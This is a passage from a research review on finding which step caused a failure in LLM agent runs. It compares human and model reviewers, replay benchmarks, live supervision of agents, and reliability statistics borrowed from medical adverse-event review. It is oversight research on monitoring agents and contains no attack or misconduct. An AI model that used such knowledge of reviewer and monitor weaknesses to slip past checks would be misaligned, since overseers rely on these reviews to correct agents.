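Claude often placed the origin of a failure earlier than the human label for the same run. This difference is also ambiguous, because the human reviewers may have leaned towards later steps or used a different definition. Wang and colleagues report that in 68 of 95 failed runs, the log contained evidence against the error before the failure. In 41 of those, the evidence was in an agent's input and no agent mentioned it. In another 19, an agent acknowledged the evidence and carried on. A reviewer who looks for the last missed chance to prevent a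 failure will therefore often have a later step to choose.

A direct test would need logs with two independent mistakes of similar seriousness. Researchers could swap the order of the mistakes and ask separate groups of reviewers which one mattered more, without telling them to prefer the earlier or the later. If reviewers chose whichever mistake came last, the preference would be due to order.

### How model reviewers can learn to name late steps

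An AI model can learn to rely on a step's position because of how a dataset was built. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, examined Who&When Pro, a collection in which researchers made agents fail by inserting an error at a chosen step. For one agent system, smolagents, the inserted error was the final step in 52% of runs. For another, ALFAgent, a rule that picked the final or second-last step was right in only 2 of 311 runs.

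The ALFAgent logs had a different giveaway. The agent's written reasoning stopped at the inserted error, so the last step with any reasoning was the right answer in 99.7% of runs. Xu and Gao trained two small models on these labels, and both scored almost perfectly. Xu and Gao then added plausible reasoning to the steps after the error, leaving the error where it was. The trained models' accuracy fell by 31 to 99 points. Whenever an answer changed from right to wrong, the new answer was a step after the error, usually near the end of the run. Models without this training lost at most 9 points.

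A developer who trained a model reviewer on such labels could therefore bias it towards blaming late steps, even if no human reviewer had that bias. The model's high score on the original test would hide the problem.

### Runs that ended in a crash

Some of the hand-built Who&When runs seem to offer a test of whom reviewers blame when the last event was not an agent's mistake. In the hand-built runs, a coordinating agent directs several others, including one that browses the web. Wang and colleagues searched all the raw logs and found that in 26 of the 58 hand-built runs, the model provider's content filter had rejected a request from the coordinating agent and crashed the system. In 25 of these, the surrounding software then printed a final answer that no agent had produced. They found no such crash in the 126 other runs.

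The human labelers named the coordinating agent in 4 of the 25 runs and another agent, usually the web browser, in the other 21. These counts are reliable because they come from a text search rather than from judgments about causes.

The last events were the coordinating agent's rejected request and the software's invented answer. Reviewers mostly blamed neither, so if their labels are wrong, last-actor bias does not explain the error. The error would be closer to the one in hospital reports, which focus on the person dealing directly with the patient and overlook the system behind them. The form may have contributed, since reviewers had to name an agent and a step and had no way to name the content filter.

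But the labels may be right, because an agent could have made a serious mistake long before the crash. Wang and colleagues' records suggest that this was common. They classify the crash as a fault in the software interface at the end of a run, and none of their 95 failed runs originated in that category. In eight runs, they recorded the crash as a second fault, independent of an earlier one that also led to the failure. Their method favours this result because it always counts the earliest fault that led to the failure as the origin.

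The earlier mistake was decisive if the run would have succeeded without it. Suppose the web-browsing agent spent twenty steps on the wrong site before the filter stopped the run. If the right site would have supplied the answer in five steps, the team would have finished before the crash, and a label blaming the browsing is correct. If the filter would have rejected the coordinating agent's request anyway, correcting the browsing would not have saved the run. The log contains only the run that crashed, so a reviewer has to guess which is true unless someone reruns the task from the browsing mistake.

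## Testing a named step by re-running the process

In a replay, someone restores a process to its state just before a chosen step, changes that step, and runs the process forward to see whether the outcome changes. Rerunning the crashed task from the browsing mistake would be an example. Replay directly tests whether a step was a decisive error, meaning a mistake whose correction would have turned failure into success. It is impossible with a patient but often possible with a software agent, because a program can save or rebuild the agent's messages, files and databases.

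Reading a log is an unreliable way to find the responsible step, even when there is a known right answer. In *VERSE*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) planted faults in successful runs of a coding agent. A language model that read the logs named the planted step or one next to it only 57.3% of the time. They also reran failed runs with steps removed, keeping only the steps needed to produce the same error. This reduced the median log from 129 steps to 8. A reviewer would have far fewer steps to consider, although some of the eight may be harmless, such as opening the file that the agent later damaged.

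### Scoring a correction against a second try

The most careful use of replay so far is a benchmark for model reviewers by Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*. The agents under review work in the simulated back office of an online shop, where they refund late deliveries and handle product recalls. A program checks the final state of the shop exactly, down to the cent. The test of a model reviewer goes as follows:

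1. The model reviewer reads the task, the list of tools and the complete log. It knows that the run failed but not why.
2. It names one step and one replacement action, such as opening a document that the agent skipped.
3. A program rebuilds the state before that step by repeating the recorded actions, and checks that every result matches the original log.
4. The program carries out the replacement action, and the same agent continues alone to the end. This happens five times, because the agent's choices vary between attempts.
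5. The program repeats the procedure with the agent's original action at the same step.
6. The score is the success rate with the replacement minus the success rate with the original action.

Canale and Soulis call this score causal repair. In symbols:

> causal repair(*t*, *a*′) = (1/5) Σ *Y*(*t*, *a*′) − (1/5) Σ *Y*(*t*, *a*ₜ)

Here *t* is the named step, *a*′ is the replacement action, and *a*ₜ is the original action. *Y* is 1 if a continuation succeeds and 0 if it fails, and each sum covers five continuations.

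Suppose an agent skips the refund policy at step 5 and refunds a customer too much at step 40. One reviewer would make it open the policy at step 5, and another would correct the amount at step 40. With invented results, the scores might be:

| Correction | Successes with the replacement | Successes with the original action | Causal repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 5: open the policy | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 80% − 40% = +40 points |
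| Step 40: refund the right amount | 4 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 80% − 0% = +80 points |

Both corrections lead to success equally often. But an agent that restarts from step 5 sometimes finds the policy without help, so the first reviewer deserves less credit.

The subtraction makes a large difference. Canale and Soulis kept only failures that agents tended to repeat, yet the agents still succeeded 27.7% of the time when the program replayed their own actions from randomly chosen steps. Without the subtraction, a reviewer who picked steps at random would have received credit for these successes.

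The benchmark has 62 failures, averaging 66 steps each. The best of 13 models, Grok 4.7, scored +51.3 points, with a margin of error of about 11 points. The lowest score was +32.3, and no difference between models was statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons. Five of the failures were not repaired by any model, and some of these may have needed more than one correction.

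Canale and Soulis also forced one strong model, GPT-6.1 Sol, to intervene at the last step of every run, but let it choose the replacement action. Its score fell from +45.2 to +28.1. Always naming the last step, which matches most labels in some collections, is therefore a poor strategy here. The model still kept more than half of its original score because an agent's last action is often to declare the task finished, and a reviewer can replace that with something the agent forgot to do. When models chose the last step themselves, their corrections worked 90% of the time.

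### A disagreement put to the test

In one run, an agent handled a customer's complaint about late deliveries. The final check found a single fault, a missing or incomplete email to the customer. The 13 model reviewers proposed these corrections:

| Correction | Model reviewers | Successes with the replacement | Successes with the original action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 43: send a different email | 9 | 5 of 5 for seven reviewers, 4 of 5 for two | 1 of 5 |
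| Step 34: look up a particular order | 2 | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Step 34: look up a different order | 1 | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Step 42: change a refund from €2.66 to €12.26 | 1 | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 |

The replay is strong evidence that the correction at step 42 was at fault. The final check had found nothing wrong with the refunds, so the new amount turned a correct refund into an error. With the original refund, the agent had to write the email again, and it evidently wrote it correctly three times out of five.

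Steps 43 and 34 both remain possible causes of the bad outcome. The three reviewers who named step 34 proposed different corrections, some of which worked more often than others. A failed replay is therefore evidence against the correction that was tested, but the step may still be the cause.

Five continuations on each side are too few to settle a single case. Even if looking up the order made no difference, all three successes among the ten continuations would be on the replacement side by chance one time in twelve. In the worst case, the margin of error on one score is about ±60 points, and reducing it to ±20 would take about 50 continuations on each side. The averages over 62 failures are much more stable.

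Replay measures success without relying on labels, so it can also test whether reviewers who agree are more likely to be right. Across all the failures, pairs of model reviewers named the same step 62% of the time. Corrections at the step that most other models had chosen scored +48.1 points, compared with +30.5 for corrections at other steps, so agreement was some evidence of a useful answer. It was far from a guarantee, since GPT-6 Astra picked the most popular step more often than any other model (87% of the time) but ranked eighth in causal repair.

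### Explaining a failure and preventing it

Canale and Soulis used the same failures to test live supervision. A model monitors each action the agent can't undo, such as a refund or an email, before the agent carries it out. The model can replace one action per run. It has no information about whether the run will fail, and the researchers mixed 25 successful runs in with the 62 failures to measure false alarms.

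Four models did both jobs. The table shows how far each raised the success rate on the 62 failing runs, in percentage points:

| Model | Explaining afterwards | Intervening live | False alarms on 25 successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | +47.1 | +45.5 | 2 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | +45.2 | +30.6 | 3 |
| GPT-6 Luna | +37.1 | +32.9 | 8 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | +32.3 | +35.5 | 1 |

Only GPT-6.1 Sol's gap of 14.5 points is statistically reliable. The model intervened in all 62 failing runs, so it did not miss the trouble. But in 40% of those runs, it intervened before the step it named when explaining the same failure. In 81% of its interventions it made the agent read something, while the other supervisors did so less than half the time. The agent could read the document and still make the same mistake.

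The live supervisor could act only before irreversible actions, but this explains little of the gap. GPT-6.1 Sol could also have acted live at 90% of the steps it named afterwards. Knowing that the run had failed, and seeing the rest of it, probably helped the model choose the right moment. The other three models did about as well live as afterwards, so the gap may be specific to this model.

All the failing runs came from three weaker agents, while most of the successful ones came from a stronger agent, so supervisors could in principle have recognised an agent's style and intervened on the weaker ones. That would have produced more false alarms on the weaker agents' successful runs than on the stronger agent's, but supervisors raised fewer (8% compared with 18%).

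### How many suspicions hold up

*DoVer* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tests several suspected mistakes in the same run, whereas ReplayRCA tests one correction per failure for each model. A team of agents often gives up on one plan and makes another, so a language model splits the log wherever a new plan begins and names a suspected mistake in each part. It then edits the plan or an instruction from the coordinating agent at that point. The system restores the earlier state, applies the edit and runs forward three times. Another model judges whether the agents carried out the edit and how much closer they came to the answer.

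Ma and colleagues tested 234 suspicions on three sets of research tasks:

| Result | Meaning | Suspicions |
|---|---|---|
| Validated | At least two of three reruns succeeded | 49 (21%) |
| Partly validated | The agents usually carried out the edit and made clear progress | 16 (7%) |
| Refuted | The agents usually carried out the edit but made little or no progress | 46 (20%) |
| Inconclusive | Anything else, often because the agents did not carry out the edit | 123 (53%) |

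Of the 111 suspicions that got a clear result, 41% were wrong by this test. One wrong suspicion was that the web-browsing agent had failed to find a data file. The model's proposed fix was an instruction to open the file, but the agent had already opened it, and the reruns failed as before.

DoVer does not replay the original action for comparison, so some suspicions may have been validated only because the agents happened to succeed on another try. This is unlikely to matter much on the two harder sets, where the agents had solved only 5 of 57 tasks on the first run. At that rate, about 2% of suspicions would be validated by chance, and Ma and colleagues validated 16%. On the easiest set they validated 35%, but the agents had solved 19 of 45 tasks on the first run. If a rerun of a failed task had a 20% chance of succeeding anyway, about 10% of suspicions would be validated by chance.

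Many results were inconclusive because the agents lacked necessary abilities, a latent condition in Reason's sense. In one run, the edited instruction was to jump to the bottom of an article, but the web-browsing agent had no function for that and scrolled down a single page. After Ma and colleagues added the function and improved how the agent handled PDF files, edits to the coordinating agent's messages could solve three tasks that had been inconclusive.

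### When more than one correction works

A successful replay shows that the run could still have been saved at a particular step, which may come long after the failure began. In the refund example, the failure begins when the agent skips the policy at step 5, but a correction at step 40 also works. Canale and Soulis count both steps as valid. Their test also gives reviewers a reason to choose late steps, because the agent then has less left to do and fewer chances to make another mistake. About 60% of the steps the models chose were in the last quarter of the run.

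A successful correction also doesn't prove that the reviewer understood the mistake. In some ReplayRCA tasks, part of the information was in images, such as photographed forms. Two of the models could read only text, but they repaired failures in these tasks about as well as the others, because making the agent open the image was often enough.

Replay can also make a harmless step look responsible if the replacement gives the agent the answer. In *CausalFlow*, Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues (2026) tried three replacements for each step and counted the step as responsible if any of them led to success. They repaired 555 of 1,299 failures this way. But the model that wrote the replacements could see the correct answer, and results on a set of hard web questions were 21 percentage points lower when it couldn't. An agent that receives the answer at step 10 may succeed whether or not step 10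 was a mistake. ReplayRCA limits this problem by allowing only one action and discarding most of the free text in it, so that reviewers can't pass instructions to the agent.

A harmless step can also qualify as responsible by luck, because only one of three reruns has to succeed. If an agent had a 10% chance of succeeding after any restart, a harmless step would qualify 27% of the time, and a 20-step run would have about five such steps. Bonagiri and colleagues found only one or two responsible steps in most repaired runs, so lucky successes were probably less common than that. For web-search tasks, though, a model predicted whether the correction would work, and nobody reran the task.

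*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) divides responsibility between steps instead of choosing one. The method uses the Shapley value, a formula from game theory. It corrects the steps one after another, records how much each correction changes the chance of failure, and averages the results over the different possible orders. In the double overdose, correcting either dose alone changes nothing, and the harm is prevented only when both are corrected. Each dose is corrected second in half of the orders, so each gets half the responsibility, even though testing them one at a time would suggest that neither was a cause.

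In the original morphine case, correcting any one of the first four steps would probably have been enough. Whichever of them is corrected first gets all the credit, so across all possible orders the doctor, the software, the pharmacist and the nurse each get a quarter. This describes the case reasonably well but doesn't help a reviewer who must name one step. Shah has tested the method only on artificial models with known causes, where it gave two interacting steps shares of 0.44 and 0.45 and an irrelevant step about zero.

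When several corrections each fix the outcome, the reviewer needs a rule for choosing between them that doesn't come from the replay. The rule in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) is to prefer the step that introduced the error, which is very similar to the rule in *LongRCA Bench*.

### Restored runs that differ from the original

Replay also depends on restoring the earlier state correctly. Two studies from November 2026 measured how often this goes wrong.

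In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) used a test environment in which tools fail at random. They saved the state at 24 points, restored it, and compared what happened next with an uninterrupted run. A fixed program replaced the agent, so any difference had to come from the restoration.

| | Tools fail 5% of the time | Tools fail 20% of the time |
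|---|---|---|
| Restored run diverged from the uninterrupted one | 9 of 24 | 20 of 24 |
| Restored copies diverged from each other | 0 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Restored run diverged after the random numbers were also restored | 0 of 24 | 0 of 24 |

The saved state did not include the software's position in the random number sequence that determined when a tool would fail. All the restored copies restarted from the same wrong position, so their results were identical but wrong, just as reviewers who share a bias can all reach the same wrong conclusion.

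The divergence never changed the final grade, because the fixed program retried until each tool worked. A language model might change its plan when a tool fails, and Pakhomov and Nijkamp did not measure how much that would matter. They note that DoVer, CausalFlow and Causal Agent Replay do not report how closely their restored runs match the originals. ReplayRCA avoids this problem because nothing in its simulated shop is random, and it checks every recorded result.

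In the other study, *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, Liu and Lu (2026) re-executed the recorded code of 71 failed runs in AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps. With the declared settings, 42 runs reproduced the same printed output, database changes and final verdict. When Liu and Lu reset the random numbers before every interaction, 68 did. Most of the extra mismatches under the declared settings were harmless differences in printed text. If only the database changes and verdict have to match, the gap between the two methods shrinks from 26 runs to 4.

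But a restored run can pass all these checks and still differ from the original in ways that matter later. Liu and Lu rebuilt one run in two ways, and both versions passed. They then added to each version the same short program that logged out and tried to use an earlier login. One version accepted the login and changed a playlist, while the other refused it. A reviewer's correction that depended on that login would have worked in one version and failed in the other.

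The language model is another source of variation. When Pakhomov and Nijkamp sent identical requests to a model hosted by another company, none of the four responses they could compare matched the original. All 34 responses matched on a model they ran themselves. Researchers who use hosted models can't expect to reproduce one run exactly, so they have to compare success rates over many continuations.

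### What replay cannot reach

The "irreversible" refunds and emails in ReplayRCA exist only in a simulation, so the program can undo them. In a real shop, the customer has read the email and may have replied. A developer could replay the run in a copy of the shop with a simulated customer, but the result would depend on how realistically that customer behaved. Runs on websites are hard to replay for a similar reason. A saved copy of the pages an agent visited doesn't include the pages it would have visited after a correction, and the live site may have changed.

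Someone also has to save enough information in advance to restart the process. The published Who&When logs contain messages but not the state of the agents, so Ma and colleagues could not restart those runs and had to collect new failures on the same tasks. An investigator who receives only the log of a serious incident would also be unable to restart the run.

Replay is also of little use for failures that rarely recur, because a correction can't improve the outcome much if the failure usually disappears without one. Canale and Soulis tried to collect failures from a stronger agent, which solved 92% of its tasks on the first attempt. Only three of its failures recurred often enough to consider, and replaying the agent's own actions in those three succeeded 60% to 80% of the time.

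### Settling a dispute between reviewers

When two reviewers name different steps, each can write down a correction, and someone can replay the run with each correction separately. If only one correction prevents the failure, the reviewer who proposed it has found a decisive error, and the other has yet to show one. If both prevent it, both errors were decisive, and the choice between them depends on the definition of the cause. If neither does, the reviewers may have proposed poor corrections, or the run may contain two errors that were each enough to cause the failure, which someone could test by correcting both in the same run. The cause may also lie outside the log, as with the missing scroll function.

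In the travel-planning log with the misread hotel prices, a reviewer could correct the first price record at step 73, re-run the process from there, and see whether the agent still misread the price of the chosen flat at step 74. Another could correct only step 74 and see whether the planner then kept to the budget. Either test would also show whether the right price would have led to an acceptable plan, which can't be determined from the log. Re-running the process would not show whether the search result at step 72 was at fault for leaving out the unit, or whether the checking agent should have caught the error, because the answers depend on what each part of the system was supposed to do.

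No study seems to have run this test on steps that independent human reviewers named. The reviewers in ReplayRCA and DoVer were language models. *TrajAudit* checked its labels by correcting the labelled steps, but finished labels don't show how often individual reviewers were right. The people who labelled runs for Li and colleagues entered the software environment to check whether an agent could have avoided a setup failure, but they traced the causes backwards from the failed test. The AGDebugger tool lets developers rewind a team of agents, edit a message and continue, so testing a named step this way is technically possible.

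The closest evidence on human labels comes from rereading the runs. Ma and colleagues reviewed 29 of the hand-built Who&When runs and judged the label uncertain in 14. In seven of these, they found no clear error at the labelled step. In nine, the agents had tried several plans, each with its own mistakes. Ma and colleagues also relied on reading, and replaying the labelled steps could show whether they or the original annotators were right.

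## Getting more reliable verdicts

Hospitals can never replay a case, and developers often can't either because nobody saved the state of the system. The verdict then depends on someone reading the record. Several methods can make these readings more reliable, but the evidence is stronger for some than for others.

### More reviewers

When reviewers rate a case separately and someone averages their ratings, their individual errors partly cancel out. Suppose that a share *r* of the variation in single ratings comes from real differences between cases, and that the rest, 1 − *r*, is error. Averaging *k* ratings leaves the real differences as they were and shrinks the error to (1 − *r*)/*k*. The reliability of the average, *R*, is therefore:

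> *R* = *r* / (*r* + (1 − *r*)/*k*) = *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

This is the Spearman-Brown formula. For three levels of single-review reliability, it gives these results:

| Reliability of one review | Average of two reviews | Reviews needed for 0.8 | Reviews needed for 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.14 (the Ottawa deaths) | 0.25 | 25 | 56 |
| 0.27 (the British deaths) | 0.43 | 11 | 25 |
| 0.35 | 0.52 | 8 | 17 |

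The last row matches the 2019 review by Manaseki-Holland and colleagues, who recommend 8 to 17 reviews per case when kappa is 0.35 and the decision is serious, such as changing a hospital's procedures or imposing sanctions. At the pace of the students who read the LongRCA logs, eight reviews of one log would take four to five hours. The second review helps most, and the eighth adds only about 0.02.

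Many reviews end in a yes or a no instead of a rating. Forster, Taljaard and colleagues (2012), in *Reliability of the Peer-Review Process for Adverse Event Rating*, calculated how many yes votes are enough. Thirty physicians each read 319 summaries of patients who got worse after leaving hospital, and judged whether medical care was to blame. The median kappa between pairs of physicians was 0.26. Using latent class analysis, as in the Ottawa study, Forster and colleagues estimated that an average physician recognised 64% of the real adverse events and correctly ruled out 83% of the other cases.

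They used these estimates to calculate how many physicians must say yes before an adverse event is at least 95% certain. The last column, calculated here from the same estimates, shows how many real adverse events would get that many yes votes.

| Physicians | Yes votes needed | Real adverse events that get enough votes |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 26% |
| 5 | 4 | 41% |
| 10 | 6 | 73% |
| 15 | 8 | 87% |

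Three physicians can reach 95% certainty only if they all agree, and requiring unanimity would miss about three quarters of real adverse events. A larger panel can reach the same certainty despite some dissent, so it would miss fewer.

These thresholds also depend on how common adverse events are. In this study they made up nearly half the cases. If they made up only 5%, three yes votes out of three would give about 74% certainty, and it would take five out of five to pass 95%.

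Neither calculation works directly when reviewers name a step, because the average of step 12 and step 40 is meaningless. Reviewers could instead take a short list of candidate steps and rate, from 0 to 100, how likely it is that correcting each one would have prevented the failure. The Spearman-Brown formula would apply to those ratings.

Both calculations also assume that reviewers' errors are independent. Suppose that *r* is 0.35, but only 0.20 of this reflects the truth and the other 0.15 comes from mistakes that reviewers share, such as judging care more harshly after a worse outcome. The average of 17 reviews would still have a reliability of 0.90, but only about half of the variation in those averages would reflect the truth. Adding reviewers could never raise that share above 57%. Removing a shared error requires changing what the reviewers see, for example by hiding the outcome,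 or using different reviewers.

Reviewers with the same professional background may share errors of this kind. *Peer review of the quality of care* reports that physicians and nurse practitioners differed systematically in how they judged staff's management of patients, which lowered reliability. A panel of only physicians would avoid that disagreement, but averaging their ratings would not remove a bias that physicians share.

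### Discussion

Hospitals often ask reviewers to discuss a case, hoping that one will point out what the other overlooked. In a test of this, 13 physicians reviewed the records of 95 patients who had developed problems in hospital, such as kidney failure or very low potassium. Each physician rated how far medical care had caused the problem and how good the care had been. They then discussed the case in pairs, cleared up factual discrepancies and rated it again.

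| Reliability of the ratings | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Cause of the problem, same pair | 0.46 | 0.71 |
| Cause of the problem, different pairs | 0.36 | 0.40 |
| Quality of care, same pair | 0.35 | 0.58 |
| Quality of care, different pairs | 0.14 | 0.17 |

Discussion greatly increased agreement between partners but hardly increased their agreement with other reviewers. To see how this can happen, suppose that half of all reviewers would blame the doctor in the morphine case and half would blame the nurse. Two reviewers working separately would agree half the time. Now suppose that pairs discuss the case until they agree. In a quarter of pairs both partners will have blamed the doctor from the start, in another quarter both will have blamed the nurse, and in the rest the more persuasive partner will win. If persuasive people are as likely to hold one view as the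 other, the pairs' verdicts will still split evenly, so two pairs will also agree only half the time.

The partners in the experiment agreed with each other more than strangers did, even before they discussed a case. They had probably learned each other's standards from earlier cases.

Averaging the partners' first ratings would have worked as well as discussion. For ratings of the problem's cause, the averages of two different pairs would have correlated at about 0.49 before discussion and 0.47 after. Averaging the ratings of two physicians who had never worked together would have given a higher reliability, about 0.53, because their errors would have been more independent.

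Improved agreement within one group of reviewers is weak evidence that a procedure works. In *A framework to assess patient-reported adverse outcomes arising during hospitalization*, three reviewers judged cases in pairs, with kappas of 0.14, 0.30 and 0.33. After they rated cases again, the kappas were between 0.62 and 0.76, but a fourth reviewer might still have disagreed with all of them.

Larger groups don't necessarily converge. *Anonymous group peer review in surgery morbidity and mortality conference* describes meetings where surgeons and trainees discussed 22 cases, and about 49 people gave anonymous verdicts on each. On average, half of them saw a problem with the quality of care, with a standard deviation of 23 percentage points across cases. With that spread, two people from the same discussion would agree on whether there was a problem about 61% of the time, compared with 50% by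 chance.

Discussion may not make verdicts more accurate either. In *Development of the Liverpool Adverse Drug Reaction Avoidability Assessment Tool*, Bracken, Nunn and colleagues (2017) had clinicians judge whether better treatment could have avoided 20 harmful drug reactions in children. Nine worked alone, and others worked in three groups of three. Individuals matched the verdict of a panel of senior investigators in 54% of cases on average, and groups matched it in 47%. Three groups are too few to show that discussion reduces accuracy, and another senior panel might have given different answers.

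Reviewers could still meet to settle facts, such as whether the pharmacist tried to phone the doctor, and then give separate verdicts. The 13 physicians' results suggest this would help only a little, because pairs of them cleared up factual discrepancies and still disagreed with other pairs.

### Training, written rules and fixed categories

There is little evidence on whether training improves agreement, because researchers usually train every reviewer before measuring it. Agreement is often low even after training. In Forster and colleagues' study, all the physician reviewers received standardised training, but one classified 7% of the cases as adverse events and another 68%. Neither years since medical school nor earlier reviewing experience predicted how a physician would rate, so a hospital could not have used either to identify the strict and lenient reviewers.

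*LongRCA Bench* has the clearest before-and-after figures. The students' agreement on which step caused the bad outcome rose from 25% to 40% after a practice round and changes to their working method, though the later logs may have been easier.

Bracken and colleagues tried three sets of written instructions. Three reviewers first used the existing Hallas scale to judge whether the treatment met the standard of good medical practice. Kappa between pairs ranged from 0.21 to 0.36. With a modified version of the scale, kappa ranged from 0.06 to 0.16. The team then designed a flow chart for judging whether a treatment guideline existed and whether staff followed it. Six reviewers used it on 50 cases. Overall kappa was 0.31, and kappa between pairs ranged from 0.12 to 0.75. The cases and some reviewers differed between versions, so these figures aren't a sound basis for ranking the three, but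 they give no sign that new wording greatly improved agreement.

Guidelines may affect agreement more than the form does. Pairs of reviewers using the flow chart gave the same answer in 80% of cancer cases on average, compared with 59% to 70% in the other specialties, though there were only nine cancer cases, so the difference could be due to chance. Cancer treatment often follows a detailed protocol, so reviewers can compare what staff did with a document. Bracken and colleagues did not hand out the guidelines, and some reviewers quoted them from memory, sometimes wrongly. Giving every reviewer the relevant guideline would be an easy improvement. For an AI agent, the equivalent is the task specification or company policy that the agent was supposed to follow.

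A finer scale does not help. In Manaseki-Holland and colleagues' study of British and American deaths, physicians' percentage ratings were no more reliable than their choices among five grades.

Reviewers using fixed categories agree most when the categories are broad. Snijders, van der Schaaf and colleagues (2009), in *Feasibility and reliability of PRISMA-Medical for specialty-based incident analysis*, tested trained safety committees in intensive care units, nearly all of them for newborns. Kappa was 0.70 to 0.81 when the committees sorted causes into technical, organisational and human. It fell to 0.53 to 0.59 for broad kinds of human error, such as a slip in a routine task or a wrongly applied rule, and to 0.40 to 0.47 for the finest categories. The study has no figures from before the training, so we can't tell how much the training contributed. The broadest categories are also the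 least useful for deciding what to fix. In the morphine case, two committees could agree on "human" while one meant the doctor and the other the nurse.

### Better evidence

Some disagreement arises because the record leaves out what a reviewer needs. To see which information matters most, Chen and colleagues hid the agents' inputs and the description of the system from a model reviewer, GPT-4o, both separately and together:

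| What the model reviewer had | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Complete log | 66% | 30% |
| No description of the system | 57% | 23% |
| No inputs | 56% | 19% |
| Neither | 54% | 17% |

Seeing the agents' inputs helped reviewers most with finding the step that caused the bad outcome. Without those inputs, a reviewer can see that an agent used a wrong number but not whether another agent supplied it.

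The comparison may exaggerate the benefit, because the people who labelled the runs had the complete logs. A model given a partial log could choose the same step a careful person would choose from that log and still be marked wrong. People might also cope worse than a model with the extra length of a complete log, but Chen and colleagues did not test people.

Other kinds of evidence added less. Without the correct answer to the task, or the test results for coding tasks, the model's accuracy at identifying the responsible step fell from 30% to 26%. When it could try out a correction and watch the agents' next three steps, accuracy rose to 33%. In one of the three systems, the model found only 8% of the responsible steps in the first third of a run, compared with 52% in the last third. Early mistakes in that system, such as a poor division of the task, often had no visible effect until much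 later, so they are hard to find even with a complete log.

### Asking a different question

A reviewer who can't reliably name one step might still be able to name a stretch of steps, which is easier. This helps when reviewers have found the same mistake but disagree about where it began. In *LongRCA Bench*, however, reviewers who disagreed had more often found different mistakes, and naming a stretch doesn't resolve that. A stretch is often enough for a developer, who will read the surrounding steps anyway. It is less useful for accountability, because neighbouring steps may belong to different agents or companies.

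Another option is to rank several candidate steps for a developer to check. *ReCast* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained a small model to score every step of a log, using the internal signals of a larger language model that had read the log. On one set of runs from TraceElephant, a collection by Chen and colleagues, the small model's top-ranked step matched the human label 36% of the time, and the labelled step was among its top five 78% of the time.

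Some of that success comes from the length of the list. A random choice matched the labelled step in about 13% of these runs, so five random choices could include it in up to 63%. Long lists can also hide large differences between methods. An older method, MASPrism, included the labelled step in its top five 75% of the time, almost as often as ReCast, but put it first only 19% of the time. A ranking is useful to a developer who can test the candidates one by one, ideally by replay, but it doesn't establish which candidate was responsible.

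Reviewers could also be allowed to answer that the cause cannot be determined, as air accident investigators are. The Liverpool flow chart has an "unassessable" category. While designing it, Bracken and colleagues recorded whether reviewers lacked information about the case or guidance on how staff should have treated it. The distinction is useful because a fuller log can supply missing information, but only a clearer standard can settle what an agent should have done.

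The option to say that the file contains too little information to judge should be separate from the rating scale. Manaseki-Holland and colleagues' reviewers chose "uncertain" in 13.5% of the British reviews and 17% of the American ones. That grade sat between "probably yes" and "probably not", so a reviewer who chose it might have thought the odds were even or might have found too little information in the file to judge.

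Allowing reviewers to abstain usually raises agreement on the remaining cases, just as dropping unsettled cases does. Researchers therefore need to report how often each reviewer abstained. Neither group tested whether the remaining verdicts were more accurate.

### Model reviewers

Model reviewers cost far less than people, so a developer can afford 8 or 17 readings of a log. The extra readings help more when the models make different mistakes.

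To label 1,496 failed runs, Jin and colleagues had GPT-5.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 each name the responsible step. All three models agreed in 766 runs (51%), and two of the three agreed in another 346 (23%). People reviewed the other 384 (26%). Assuming no two models agreed in those 384 runs, the average pair agreed on 59% of all runs. The runs averaged 26 steps, so the 59% is not directly comparable with the students' 40% on 156-step logs.

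Jin and colleagues describe human review only for the 384 disputed runs, so a mistake shared by at least two models went into the labels without review. The labels still carry useful information, since ReCast, after training on them, matched the human labels in 45% of the automatically assembled Who&When runs and 33% of the hand-built ones, more than any other method in the comparison.

But models can agree with each other much more than they agree with people. Three other models, each reading the whole log at once, matched the human labels in at most 27% of runs in each of four sets. These were different models reading different runs, so shared mistakes may not explain the gap, but the gap is still a reason to have people check a random sample of the unanimous verdicts.

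Combining models from different companies helps more than asking the same model repeatedly. In and colleagues scored how closely a model's ranking of faulty steps matched the ranking from their three experts, where 1 is a perfect match:

| Who read the log | Hand-built teams | Automatically assembled teams |
|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.13 | 0.31 |
| Best single model, three readings | 0.44 | 0.79 |
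| Best single model, ten readings | 0.49 | 0.79 |
| Best mix of three models, one reading each | 0.50 | 0.82 |

Three readings by different models did slightly better than ten by any one model. Different models also disagreed with each other more than repeated readings by one model did. This fits the assumption behind the Spearman-Brown formula, since readings by the same model share its habits and their errors cancel out less. The advantage is small, though, and it comes from the best of four mixes that In and colleagues tried, so it may be partly luck. Some of the gain may also come from longer lists, because models that disagree name more steps between them and the score covers the top five.

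A model is most useful as an additional reviewer when people haven't seen its answer. Suppose a model names the wrong step in 40 of 100 runs, and a person working alone would name a different step in 36 of those 40, which signals that those runs need another look. If the person instead sees the model's answer first, and half the time accepts it without searching, only about 18 of the 40 mistakes will produce a disagreement, and the other 22 will look like confirmed verdicts.

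*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, a technical review by Jarmak (2026), recommends that people keep control of assigning causes. A person who only approves a model's drafts has nominal control. It is better for the person to write down which step caused the bad outcome and why, then read the model's answer and record any change of mind. Rosset and colleagues used this order, and the model's answers still alerted reviewers to problems they had missed. Keeping both answers also lets a developer measure how often people change their minds and, when a replay is possible, whether the changes are improvements.

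## Estimating how reliable step-level oversight can be

No study has used replay to check the steps that individual human reviewers named, so nobody knows how often people are right about a long agent log. But disagreement limits how accurate reviewers can be, so agreement rates allow a rough estimate. The best agreement figure for long logs comes from *LongRCA Bench*, where two students working independently on the same log named the same step 40.3% of the time.

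### From agreement to accuracy

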